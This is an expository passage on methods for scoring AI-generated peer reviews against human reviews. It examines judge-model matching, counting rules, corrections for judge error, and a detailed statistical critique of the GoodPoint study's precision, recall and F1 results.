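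Similarity can't settle the remaining cases, because even in the highest range a quarter of the human–human pairs and a third of the human–model pairs don't match. So GPT-5.2 judges each remaining pair. Its prompt includes the four-part definition and instructions to reject pairs that raise different issues about the same topic, share only keywords, or combine praise with criticism. It receives the paper's abstract but not the full text. If one comment mentions "Table 3" and the other "the main comparison", GPT-5.2 has to guess whether they have the same target. Kim and colleagues gave their judge model the full text and relevant images.

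The human annotators also found the task difficult. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.642 for human–human pairs and 0.655 for human–model pairs. Mun and colleagues call this agreement moderate and attribute the disagreements to differences in granularity and to subjective decisions in borderline cases. The labels used as the correct answers for GPT-5.2 are therefore uncertain.

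Measured against those labels, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.868 on human–human pairs and 0.906 on human–model pairs. (This F1 measures how well the judge model identifies matches, not how good a review is.) The human–model figure depends heavily on a few pairs. It averages F1 over the three similarity ranges that passed the filter, weighted by how many pairs each contains in the full data, and the lowest range has 75.3% of the weight. GPT-5.2 judged all 20 sampled pairs in that range correctly, for an F1 of 1, but only two of them were true matches. If it had missed one of those two, the overall F1 would have dropped from 0.906 to about 0.66. In the middle range, GPT-5.2 found four of the eight true matches and accepted two false ones, for an F1 of 0.57.

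On human–human pairs, GPT-5.2's errors were nearly all missed matches. It found 22 of the 28 true matches in the sample and accepted one false match. Since these matches determine the consensus set, the set will be missing some points that two reviewers shared. A model that raises one of those points gets no credit for it, and its precision falls.

### Repeated passes and a test of specificity

*MARG* describes a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, GPT-4 reads all the comments from an AI review and a human review and lists the pairs that match. Its answers vary between runs, so the researchers run it five times, shuffling the comments and the order of the two reviews each time, and keep every pair that appears in at least two runs. This takes far fewer calls than judging each pair separately, since an AI review with 20 comments and a human review with five would make 100 pairs.

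The two-of-five rule tolerates omissions better than errors. If the runs are independent, a true match that GPT-4 lists in half of its runs has an 81% chance of being on at least two lists, and a false match that it lists in one run out of ten has an 8% chance. But shuffling won't remove a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time, such as treating any two comments about datasets as the same.

In the second stage, GPT-4 rates each surviving pair on two scales. Relatedness can be none, weak, medium or high. Relative specificity records whether the AI's comment is less specific than the human's, equally specific or more specific. A pair counts as a match if its relatedness is medium or high and the AI's comment is at least as specific as the human's.

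This rule rejects the pair about baselines, which GPT-4 rated as highly related, because the human named two baselines and the AI named none. It accepts the pair about datasets, which had medium relatedness, because the AI's comment was more specific. This result is debatable, since authors who followed either comment about baselines would do roughly the same thing, while adding datasets would not necessarily fix the problem the human saw. *MARG* acknowledges that some of its matches are questionable. In one, a request for a "more thorough comparison" with baselines matched a human comment that the method performed worse than the baselines in some cases.

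The specificity test also lets a precise AI comment match a vague human one, but not the reverse. This prevents a model from gaining matches through remarks that would apply to any paper.

The researchers measured recall at every combination of thresholds for two systems to see how much the thresholds mattered. One was their own system, MARG-S, in which several copies of GPT-4 divide up the paper and discuss it, and the other was the simpler GPT-4 method that Liang and colleagues had tested in 2023. The simpler method had very high recall at the loosest settings, but its recall fell sharply when either threshold rose by one step. MARG-S lost little recall when the specificity threshold rose, since most of its comments were more specific than the human ones. It did lose recall when a match required high relatedness, so many of its matches were specific comments that made a somewhat different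 point from the human's.

Published overlap figures may also differ so much because some matching rules are stricter than others. Under *MARG*'s default settings, only 9% to 12% of one human reviewer's comments matched another's, while Liang and colleagues reported 35.25% for ICLR. The two studies used different papers, but *MARG* attributes its lower figures mainly to the second stage of matching.

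### Scores without a yes or no

An evaluator can avoid choosing a threshold by giving partial credit for similarity. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AAAR-1.0*, a benchmark of research tasks, do this for the weaknesses that models find in 993 ICLR submissions. They calculate their "S-Precision" in three steps:

1. For each of the model's comments, find the most similar comment by each human reviewer, using embeddings.
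2. Average those similarities over the reviewers.
3. Average the results over all the model's comments.

S-Recall works in the other direction, starting from each human comment and finding the most similar comment by the model.

Suppose that two comments making the same point have a similarity of 0.9 and that two unrelated comments about the same paper have a similarity of 0.4. With three reviewers, a model's comment then scores as follows:

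| Reviewers who made the same point | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 3 | 0.90 |
| Two | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 3 | 0.73 |
| One | (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 3 | 0.57 |
| None | (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 3 | 0.40 |

The score rises with the number of reviewers who agree, much as the weights do in the Pyramid method, and a point made by only one reviewer still counts. However, a comment that matches no reviewer's still gets 0.40, whether it is a real discovery or nonsense.

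This high floor leaves little room for differences between models. The 11 systems that Lou and colleagues tested range from small open models to OpenAI's o1-preview, but all scored between 40.0% and 44.6% on S-Precision. Mixtral had the highest S-Precision score but the lowest diversity score, 0.98 compared with 7.69 for human reviewers. Diversity measures how varied a model's comments are and how specific they are to each paper. General remarks may do well on S-Precision because they are moderately similar to many different comments.

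Embeddings are also worse than language models at deciding whether two comments make the same point. On 164 pairs that Kim and colleagues labelled by hand, two embedding models with a tuned cut-off were right 77.4% and 80.5% of the time, while six language models were right 89.0% to 92.7% of the time.

### One broad comment, several narrow ones

With yes-or-no matches, the evaluator still has to decide how many matches one comment can have. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University, sets no limit. It uses the language model Qwen3-235B to split each review into separate points and to decide whether each AI point matches each human point. It calculates precision against the union of the human reviews. For recall, it calculates the share of each reviewer's points that the AI's points match, then takes the highest share, which it calls "Max-Recall".

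The recall uses one reviewer because experts disagree. A good AI review should agree closely with at least one of them but need not cover everything that all of them said. In the invented example, Model A covers both of R1's comments, so its Max-Recall is 1 even though it missed the dataset and the leak. Model B's Max-Recall is also 1. Each model's precision is the same as it was against the union, but their F1 scores, which were tied there, are now 1 for A and 0.67 for B.

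Adding another reviewer's comments cannot lower either measure. If a fourth reviewer found ten more serious flaws that A had missed, A would still score 1 on both. Max-Recall is also easy to raise when one reviewer wrote very little, since a model that matches the only point in a review covers all of it.

One-to-one counting, the alternative to unlimited matching, allows each comment at most one match. The two methods give very different results when comments differ in breadth. In the table below, every narrow comment is a specific case of the broad one, and the judge model accepts every pair.

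| AI comments | Human comments | Counting method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad | Five narrow | Many-to-many | 1/1 | 5/5 | **1** |
| One broad | Five narrow | One-to-one | 1/1 | 1/5 | **0.33** |
| Five narrow | One broad | Many-to-many | 5/5 | 1/1 | **1** |
| Five narrow | One broad | One-to-one | 1/5 | 1/1 | **0.33** |

Many-to-many counting lets one comment match several others, so a vague comment such as "the experiments are too weak" can earn as much credit as five specific requests. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* counts matches this way. For one ICLR paper, a single broad strength named by the model Llama 4 Scout matched six separate strengths named by human reviewers, while one-to-one counting would have credited it with one match. The researchers kept many-to-many counting but restricted their main measure to weaknesses, where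 they found that matches usually concern a specific limitation.

Li and colleagues' results fit the idea that praise is easier to match. Of the 15 systems they tested, 14 had higher recall for strengths than for weaknesses. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a recall of 0.39 for strengths and 0.16 for weaknesses. The breadth of praise may not be the only reason, because papers usually state their own strengths and a model can repeat them.

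One-to-one counting has its own problems. In the last row of the table, for example, the human asked for tests on more datasets, and the AI suggested five suitable ones in separate comments. Four of these count as errors, but all five would have counted as one correct comment if the AI had put them in a single sentence. Duplicates in the reference set cause a similar problem. If R1's and R2's complaints about the missing baseline stay in the set as two comments, a model has to make the complaint twice to cover both.

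A fair one-to-one score uses the pairing with the most matches. Suppose one AI comment matches human points 1 and 2, and another matches only point 1. Pairing the first comment with point 1 leaves the second unmatched, but pairing it with point 2 leaves point 1 for the second comment, which gives two matches.

*MARG*'s specificity test deals with part of the problem. With that test, many-to-many counting would match the broad AI comment to none of the five narrow human ones. But it would still match five narrow AI comments to one broad human comment, so a model could raise its precision by splitting a safe point into several.

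### Correcting for the judge model's errors

A judge model with high accuracy can still produce mostly false matches, because true matches are rare. Each comment in one review has at most a few counterparts in another, so nearly all possible pairs are non-matches, and even a small error rate on them can produce many false matches.

Two rates describe a judge model's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that it accepts, and specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects. (This specificity has nothing to do with how specific a comment is.) For GPT-5.4, the judge model in Kim and colleagues' comparison of expert and AI reviews, the sensitivity was 87.1% and the specificity 96.8%. The observed match rate combines correct acceptances with false ones:

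- Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which Kim and colleagues applied to their results:

- True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge model accepts 5% of pairs, the estimated true rate is (0.05 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.018 ÷ 0.839, or about 2.1%. Among 10,000 pairs, that means:

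| | Judge model accepts | Judge model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True matches | 187 | 28 | 215 |
| Non-matches | 313 | 9,472 | 9,785 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

About 63% of the accepted pairs are false matches. The same judge model looked far more reliable on the 164 pairs that Kim and colleagues used to measure the error rates, where 61 of the 64 pairs it accepted were true matches. But 70 of the 164 pairs (43%) were true matches to begin with, so there were relatively few non-matches to accept by mistake.

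The correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. The 96.8% figure comes from three mistakes on 94 non-matching pairs. The correction would change an observed rate of 5% to 3.4% with two mistakes, 0.9% with four, and a negative number with five. Kim and colleagues included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, which are wide as a result. Their corrected match rate for human–AI pairs is 5.1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 9.0%.

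The test pairs may also have been harder than typical ones. In 27 of the 94 non-matching pairs (29%), the two comments criticized the same target for different reasons, which makes them easy to confuse. Such pairs made up only about 16% of the human–AI non-matches in the full data. If all three mistakes were on these harder pairs, the judge model would wrongly accept about 1.7% of non-matches in the full data instead of 3.2%, and an observed rate of 5% would be corrected to 3.8%. The test set contained no human–human pairs, so applying the correction to agreement between human reviewers assumes that the judge model handles their comments equally well.

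False matches affect precision more than the rate per pair suggests, because a model's comment needs only one match to count as correct. If the judge model wrongly accepts 3.2% of non-matches and its errors are independent, a comment that makes a point no human made has an 18% chance of at least one false match when compared with six reference comments. With 26 reference comments, about as many as three reviewers wrote in Kim and colleagues' data, the chance is 57%. Even with an error rate of 1.7%, the chance with 26 comments is more than a third. Part of the rise in precision when an evaluator switches from a consensus set to a union can therefore come from the judge model's mistakes.

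Filtering out dissimilar pairs first, as Mun and colleagues do, reduces this problem because it removes most of the non-matches before they reach the judge model. By their annotators' labels, roughly 18% of the human–model pairs that pass the filter are true matches.

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects only the overall rate and can't identify which matches are false. Two methods can produce the same overall rate and still match different comments. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* tested this by matching the same comments once with GPT-5.5, which had the full paper, and once with embeddings. The share of human weaknesses covered was 0.37 with GPT-5.5 and 0.36 with embeddings, but the agreement between the two sets of matched pairs was only 0.39. Either method would have worked for measuring average coverage alone, but the researchers kept GPT-5.5 because they also wanted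 to know how many of the serious weaknesses each model had found, which depends on which pairs match.

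## Precision, recall and F1 against consensus: the GoodPoint test

After the judge model decides which comments match, the evaluator must choose how to count them. Mun and colleagues made this choice in GoodPoint, an April 2026 project in which they trained a small language model to comment on papers. Their model had higher consensus precision than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, two much larger commercial models, but did far worse than GPT-5.2 on another of their measures.

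### Which comments enter the reference set

The data come from 19,000 ICLR papers. ICLR publishes its reviews with the authors' replies, so GPT-4.1 could label how the authors responded to each comment. One label records whether they agreed with the comment, rebutted it or left their view unclear. Another records what they said they would do, such as revise the paper, leave the matter to future work or point to a passage that already addresses it.

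A comment enters the reference set if it meets three conditions:

1. At least one other reviewer of the paper made a matching comment.
2. The authors agreed that the comment was valid.
3. The authors committed to acting on it.

The second and third conditions make this set narrower than an ordinary consensus set. In the invented example, R1 and R2 both complained about the missing baseline. If the authors replied that the baseline was designed for a different task, the set would exclude the complaint, and a model that made it would lose precision.

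This removes some mistaken complaints that two reviewers happen to share, but it also lets authors veto criticism of their own work. ICLR authors write their replies while reviewers can still change their scores, so they have a reason to promise small revisions and dispute any criticism that would get the paper rejected. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that rebuttal incentives, time constraints and community norms affect the replies. The labels also record promises, which the authors may not have kept.

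To check the labels, two members of the team annotated 111 comments. They agreed on validity for 87.4% of the comments and on the authors' action for 91.9%. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.000 for validity and 0.271 for action. Kappa can be this low despite high agreement when nearly every comment gets the same label, so the researchers prefer a version that adjusts for the imbalance, which gives 0.748 and 0.838. The sample has too few rebutted comments to measure how reliably anyone recognizes a rebuttal.

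### Precision and recall count different things

GoodPoint combines these two measures into F1 with the usual formula:

- Precision = the model's comments that match at least one reference comment ÷ all the model's comments
- Recall = the reference comments that match at least one of the model's comments ÷ all the reference comments

(The published recall formula divides by a set that the caption defines as the *matched* consensus comments. Taken literally, that would give every model with a match a recall of 1, so the denominator must be the whole reference set.)

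The numerator is a count of model comments for precision and a count of human comments for recall. The two counts can differ because GoodPoint uses many-to-many counting.

This matters because Mun and colleagues don't describe merging different reviewers' versions of the same issue. Their illustration keeps the overlapping comments from R1, R2 and R3 as separate items. They used embeddings to remove overlapping human comments from the data for one stage of training, but they mention no similar step for the test.

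Without merging, recall gives more weight to issues that more reviewers raised. If R3 in the invented example had also complained about the missing baseline, the reference set would contain three comments about the baseline and two about the notation.

| What the model writes | Precision | Recall, versions kept separate | Recall, versions merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comment on the baseline | 1/1 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
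| One comment on the notation | 1/1 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Three comments on the baseline | 3/3 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| One comment on the baseline, three that match nothing | 1/4 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

The weights resemble those of the Pyramid method, except that a point from only one reviewer gets no weight. A model that tends to raise the points that the most humans raised, as GPT-4 did in Liang and colleagues' test, will therefore have higher recall here than against a merged set.

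Precision is not weighted this way, so a model gets the same credit for matching a point that four reviewers made as for matching one that two made.

The average paper in the test has 5.97 reference comments. Each has a counterpart in another review, so they may represent only about three separate issues.

### Two ways to train a small reviewer

Both GoodPoint models start from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. Mun and colleagues trained the first, GoodPoint-SFT, by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. The examples were human comments that the papers' authors had accepted and promised to act on.

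GoodPoint-DPO is GoodPoint-SFT trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of texts, one better than the other, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Some pairs contained real comments. For others, GPT-5 mini spoiled a good comment by making it generic, vague, inaccurate, inessential or unsupportive.

A judge model then tried to identify how each comment had changed. It recognized 99.2% of the inaccurate versions but only 62.5% of the generic ones, even though being too generic was one of the main faults the training was meant to correct. The researchers discarded the pairs that failed this check.

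The consensus test covers 943 papers, 424 from ICLR 2020–2025 and 519 from ICLR 2026. Mun and colleagues compared the two GoodPoint models with the original Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B (another small open model), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They drew five comments at random from each model's review of a paper, which limits the effect of review length on the scores. GoodPoint-SFT wrote only 4.15 comments on average, so for many papers all of its comments counted.

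The four models without GoodPoint training got a short prompt to act as an expert researcher and generate constructive feedback. It did not instruct them to put the most important points first or to write what an ICLR reviewer would write. GoodPoint-SFT was trained on thousands of ICLR comments, so the test compares a specialized model with general models that had little guidance about the task.

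### The scores

The table shows the results for all 943 papers. Figures with only two decimals are estimates calculated from the published results for the two groups of years.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodPoint-SFT | **0.138** | 0.112 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.130 | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.128 | **0.17** | **0.13** |
| GoodPoint-DPO | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
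| Qwen3-8B (original) | 0.069 | 0.08 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Supervised fine-tuning doubled Qwen3-8B's precision and raised its F1 by 58.8%. GoodPoint-SFT had the highest precision, but both commercial models had clearly higher recall and F1.

All the scores are low. About 86% of GoodPoint-SFT's comments and 87% of GPT-5.2's match nothing in the reference set. Because the reference set is narrow, most of these unmatched comments could still be correct.

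The averages also show how far the two numerators can differ. GPT-5.2's precision of 0.130 on five comments means about 0.65 matching comments per paper. Its recall of 0.165, on an average of 5.97 reference comments, means roughly one matched human comment per paper, so each matching GPT-5.2 comment covers about 1.5 human ones on average. The same calculation for GoodPoint-SFT gives about 1.2. GPT-5.2's comments may be broader, or it may more often raise issues that three or four reviewers shared. These figures are rough because the published scores average each paper's ratio instead of dividing totals.

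The commercial models were a few months old when GoodPoint came out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated December 11, and Kilpatrick (2025) announced Google's model six days later in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI's current ones are GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The table is still useful evidence of how the measure behaves, but its ranking of AI reviewers is out of date.

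### Why F1 is lower than the formula suggests

With a precision of 0.138 and a recall of 0.112, the F1 formula gives 0.124. The reported F1 for GoodPoint-SFT is 0.108.

The likely reason is that Mun and colleagues calculated F1 for each paper and then averaged the results. A small example with two papers shows the effect:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
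| Paper 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Average of the two papers | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.33** |
| Formula applied to the averages | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.60** |

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found the same ambiguity in classification, where researchers average over categories instead of papers. They call the first quantity "averaged F1" and the second "F1 of averages", and show that the two can differ by up to 0.5. Averaged F1 is never higher than F1 of averages, because high precision on one paper can't make up for low precision on another.

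Averaging paper by paper is the better choice here because an author receives one review, and high recall on someone else's paper doesn't improve that review. But many papers will have an F1 of exactly 0. If each of five comments independently has a 13% chance of matching, none of them matches on about half the papers. The reported average therefore combines many zeros with a smaller number of much higher scores.

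GoodPoint-SFT and GPT-5.2 rank in the same order under either method, although applying the formula to GPT-5.2's averages gives an F1 of 0.145 instead of the reported 0.130. But anyone comparing F1 scores from two studies should check which method each one used, since the two methods' results for GoodPoint-SFT differ by 0.016, twice its lead over GPT-5.2 on precision.

### How uncertain is a lead of 0.008?

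Mun and colleagues estimate uncertainty by bootstrap resampling, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. After 1,000 rounds, they report 95% confidence intervals that extend less than 0.001 on either side of every score. GoodPoint-SFT's lead of 0.008 over GPT-5.2 is much larger than that, but the intervals don't cover all the uncertainty, so the lead is still open to doubt.

Intervals that narrow can't account for the variation between papers. When a model makes five comments on a paper, each match changes its precision on that paper by 0.2. But for the average over 943 papers to be accurate to within 0.001, the precision on individual papers would need a standard deviation of only about 0.016.

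A rough calculation gives a more realistic margin. Five comments on each of 943 papers make 4,715 comments. If each has a 13% chance of matching, the expected number of matches is 613, with a standard deviation of 23. The total would be within 45 of that number about 95% of the time, a margin of about 0.01 in precision. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because comments on the same paper are not independent, as some papers have many reference comments to match and others have very few.

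GoodPoint-SFT's lead of 0.008 in precision over GPT-5.2 amounts to 38 comments out of 4,715. Each model's precision has a margin of error of 0.01, so the margin for the difference between them is about 0.014, which is larger than the lead. GoodPoint-SFT may well be slightly more precise, but testing on another 943 papers from the same conference could easily reverse the order.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty that help to explain the narrow intervals. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. The variances add up:

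- Total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Running a model many times on the same questions and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In GoodPoint, each paper corresponds to a question. If the 1,000 rounds repeated the random draw of five comments on the same papers, they would show how precisely the average was known for those papers, but not how it would change with other papers. The published description doesn't make clear whether the rounds worked this way, but if they did, the intervals would be very narrow.

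Wang recommends comparing models question by question. If two models score well on the same papers, subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation. All six models reviewed the same papers, so this could reduce the margin of 0.014. But for the lead of 0.008 to become statistically significant, the two models' precision would need a correlation of roughly 0.7 across papers, which seems unlikely when chance has so much influence on whether any of five comments matches.

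GPT-5.2's 0.053 lead over GoodPoint-SFT in recall is much less likely to be due to chance. Even if every paper's recall were either 0 or 1, the widest possible spread, the margin of error for the difference would be only about 0.03.

### Older papers and ICLR 2026

The results by year give another reason for caution about the precision ranking.

| Model | Precision, 2020–2025 | Precision, 2026 | Recall, 2026 | F1, 2026 |
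|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodPoint-SFT | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| GoodPoint-DPO | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B (original) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On the 2026 papers, Gemini 3 Flash has slightly higher precision than GoodPoint-SFT (0.149 against 0.145), though the difference is far too small to mean anything by itself. GoodPoint-SFT's overall lead over Gemini, which the abstract of the project's conference version still reports, therefore comes entirely from the older papers. Its lead there is about 0.03, larger than the margin of error of roughly 0.02 for 424 papers.

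One possible explanation is that GoodPoint-SFT had learned what reviewers in those years tended to ask for. Mun and colleagues kept the 2026 papers out of the training data to test whether the results would hold for a new year. GoodPoint-SFT's precision did not fall in 2026, so something the model had learned carried over, but Gemini's precision rose more.

The reviews may also have changed. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on the ICLR 2026 reviews. The detector classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Pangram also ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it classified none of them as fully AI-generated.

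If 21% of reviews are AI-generated and spread at random, about one in five papers with four reviewers has at least two such reviews, and any point they share can enter the "human" consensus. A commercial model may match such points more easily because a similar model wrote them. Precision rose in 2026 for both commercial models and fell for the two untrained small ones, which fits this explanation. But it also rose for both GoodPoint models, and Mun and colleagues don't report scores with AI-generated reviews removed, so the cause remains uncertain.

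### Is the more precise model the better critic?

Mun and colleagues take GoodPoint-SFT's high precision as a sign of "more selective and high-fidelity critiques with fewer low-quality comments", but their other results are hard to reconcile with this interpretation.

One of those results is a predicted success rate. A language model, trained on comments and author replies from 3,000 papers, predicts whether the authors would agree with a comment and act on it. GPT-5 mini also scores each comment for qualities such as accuracy and specificity, and a filter based on average human scores removes weak comments. A comment counts as successful if it passes the filter and the first model predicts that the authors would both agree and act.

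| Model | Consensus precision | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GoodPoint-SFT | 0.138 | 9.2% |
| GoodPoint-DPO | 0.09 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.130 | 45.8% |

By this measure, GPT-5.2's comments succeed about five times as often as GoodPoint-SFT's. If precision showed which model made fewer low-quality comments, the two models should have had similar scores.

The success rate also has problems. In a test on 1,000 human comments, the response model judged validity correctly 71.7% of the time. The authors had agreed with 864 of those comments, so a program that always answered "valid" would have been right 86.4% of the time. The low accuracy is partly because the researchers trained the response model on a balanced mix so that it would learn to recognize the rarer rebuttals. GPT-5 mini might also be biased toward the style of GPT-5.2, which comes from the same company. The exact percentages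 are therefore not very reliable, though only a very strong bias would produce a fivefold difference.

Mun and colleagues also asked 13 authors to judge comments on their own papers. Each author saw up to five random comments from each of three models, in shuffled order.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GoodPoint-DPO | Qwen3-8B (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments judged | 65 | 62 | 65 |
| Valid | 72.3% | 58.1% | 41.5% |
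| Author would act on it | 56.9% | 40.3% | 32.3% |
| Specificity (1–5) | 4.42 | 3.50 | 2.89 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.40 | 2.77 | 2.25 |

The authors preferred Gemini on every question, and they preferred GoodPoint-DPO to the model it was trained from, but the study is small. Mun and colleagues mark the difference in validity between Gemini and GoodPoint-DPO as statistically significant, but the counts (47 of 65 and 36 of 62) give a p-value of about 0.1 on a standard test. The gaps in specificity and helpfulness support Gemini's lead more strongly.

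The human study did not include GoodPoint-SFT or GPT-5.2. No author has therefore judged comments from the model with the highest precision, so there is no direct human evidence for the claim that its critiques are "high-fidelity". The study does support the claim that GoodPoint's full training improves a small model's comments.

The authors' answers also show that AI reviewers often ask for something the paper already contains. Depending on the model, the authors rejected 4.6% to 24.2% of its comments as invalid while pointing to existing content, compared with 1.3% of human reviewers' comments. Consensus precision can't identify this fault because it treats such a comment like any other unmatched one.

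*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later project, has a similar pattern of results. Ma and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 pairs of criticisms and author replies to suggest specific revisions. Human raters found its suggestions more useful for revising a paper but still saw a gap in technical accuracy. Ma and colleagues measured text similarity and had judge models apply a checklist to each comment. They did not use consensus matching, so their model can't be placed in GoodPoint's ranking.

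### What imitation and preference training changed

Of the two GoodPoint models, GoodPoint-SFT has the higher consensus precision and GoodPoint-DPO has the higher predicted success rate. To see where the gains came from, Mun and colleagues divided the successful comments into those that matched a human consensus comment and those that didn't. The table shows how the share of each kind changed from the original Qwen3-8B.

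| Successful comments | GoodPoint-SFT | GoodPoint-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | +64% | +93% |
| Unmatched, all topics | +24% | +88% |
| Unmatched, asking for more datasets | +88% | +173% |
| Unmatched, asking for ablations | +6% | +108% |
| Unmatched, on theoretical soundness | −37% | +14% |
| Unmatched, on the paper's novelty | −55% | −100% |

GoodPoint-SFT improved mainly on points that humans had also made, as one would expect from a model trained to imitate human comments. Mun and colleagues say that its gains on unmatched points were concentrated in requests for more datasets, which suit many papers. GoodPoint-DPO improved almost as much on unmatched points as on matched ones, and over a wider range of topics, but it no longer made any successful comments about novelty.

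(GoodPoint-DPO's gains on matched and unmatched comments are both larger than its overall gain of 83.7% in predicted success. That can't happen if the two groups together make up all the successful comments, so the breakdown probably uses a slightly different set of comments from the headline figure.)

The table helps explain how the two measures can rank the models differently. GoodPoint-SFT's precision doubled, but its share of comments that both matched and succeeded rose by only 64%, so its additional matches were less likely than the original model's to count as successful. GoodPoint-DPO's precision rose by about a third, while its share of matched and successful comments nearly doubled. Imitation seems to have taught the model which points reviewers make, and preference training to make them in a form authors could use.

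This advantage did not carry over to consensus matching on older papers, where GoodPoint-DPO's precision was 0.004 lower than the original Qwen3-8B's and its recall was 0.019 lower. On the 2026 papers, it scored higher than the original model on both measures and had slightly higher recall than GoodPoint-SFT, 0.126 against 0.118. An evaluator with only the consensus scores on the older papers would have concluded that preference training had undone all the gains from imitation, even though the predicted success rate rose from 9.2% to 14.7% during that stage.

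## Why precision can reward saying less

GoodPoint-SFT had the highest precision in the GoodPoint test and also wrote the shortest reviews, averaging 4.15 comments compared with 20.72 for GPT-5.2. Mun and colleagues call its critiques "more selective", but precision can rise whether a reviewer leaves comments out for good reasons or bad ones.

### Four ways to be selective

A model can raise its precision in at least four ways:

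- making fewer comments, and stopping before it gets to its weaker ones
- putting its most important comments first, if the evaluator scores only the top of the list
- keeping to obvious points that most reviewers would make
- withholding correct comments that other reviewers are unlikely to make

A consensus score does not reward these according to how much they help the author. In the invented example, only two of Model B's eight comments (on the baseline and the notation) matched the consensus, and its most important one, about the data leak, did not. Suppose B cuts its review before submitting it:

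| What B submits | Comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full review | 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Four comments picked at random (average result) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Everything except the wrong and trivial comments | 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The data leak and the baseline | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the leak, the dataset and two useful new points | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
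| The baseline and the notation | 2 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

An author would want B to remove the wrong comment and the trivial one, which would raise its precision to 0.33. If B instead keeps those two and removes its useful new points, including the leak and the dataset, its precision rises to 0.5, even though the author loses most of the review's value. An author with time for only two comments would want to hear about the leak and the baseline. A review with only those two comments also gets 0.5, half the score of a review that covers the baseline and the notation.

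Making fewer comments raises precision only if the missing comments were less likely to match than the rest. If B drops comments at random, it loses matching and unmatched ones in proportion, so its precision stays about the same. For most models, the extra comments probably are less likely to match, because the models run out of good points. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found a similar pattern in factual writing. Longer answers contained a smaller share of true statements, mainly because the models had used up the facts they knew.

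Whether a short review helps the reader depends on why it is short. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewing system that can run on different language models. With Grok 4.1 Fast, it made an average of 2.2 comments on strong papers and 6.8 on weak ones, with strength measured by citations, awards and review scores. A reviewer should say less about a paper that has less wrong with it. But when the researchers planted errors in other papers, the system caught only 52.6% of them with Grok, compared with 71.6% with GPT-5.5, which wrote much longer reviews, so the Grok reviews were probably short partly because they missed problems.

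Code-review tools can also reach similar precision either by making few comments or by filtering them. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared several tools against a reference set of 1,505 comments. OpenAI's Codex had a precision of 28% but found only 5% of the reference comments, probably because it stopped early on most pull requests. The paper's own tool had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, depending on the model it used. The paper attributes these results to a separate module that checks the draft comments.

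Putting important comments first helps every reader, and anyone who wants the rest can keep reading. Ordinary precision doesn't reward this, because it doesn't depend on the order of the comments. AI reviewers could prioritize better. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed participants in the AAAI-26 conference about its human and AI reviews. Respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely than the human ones to overemphasize minor issues, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale.

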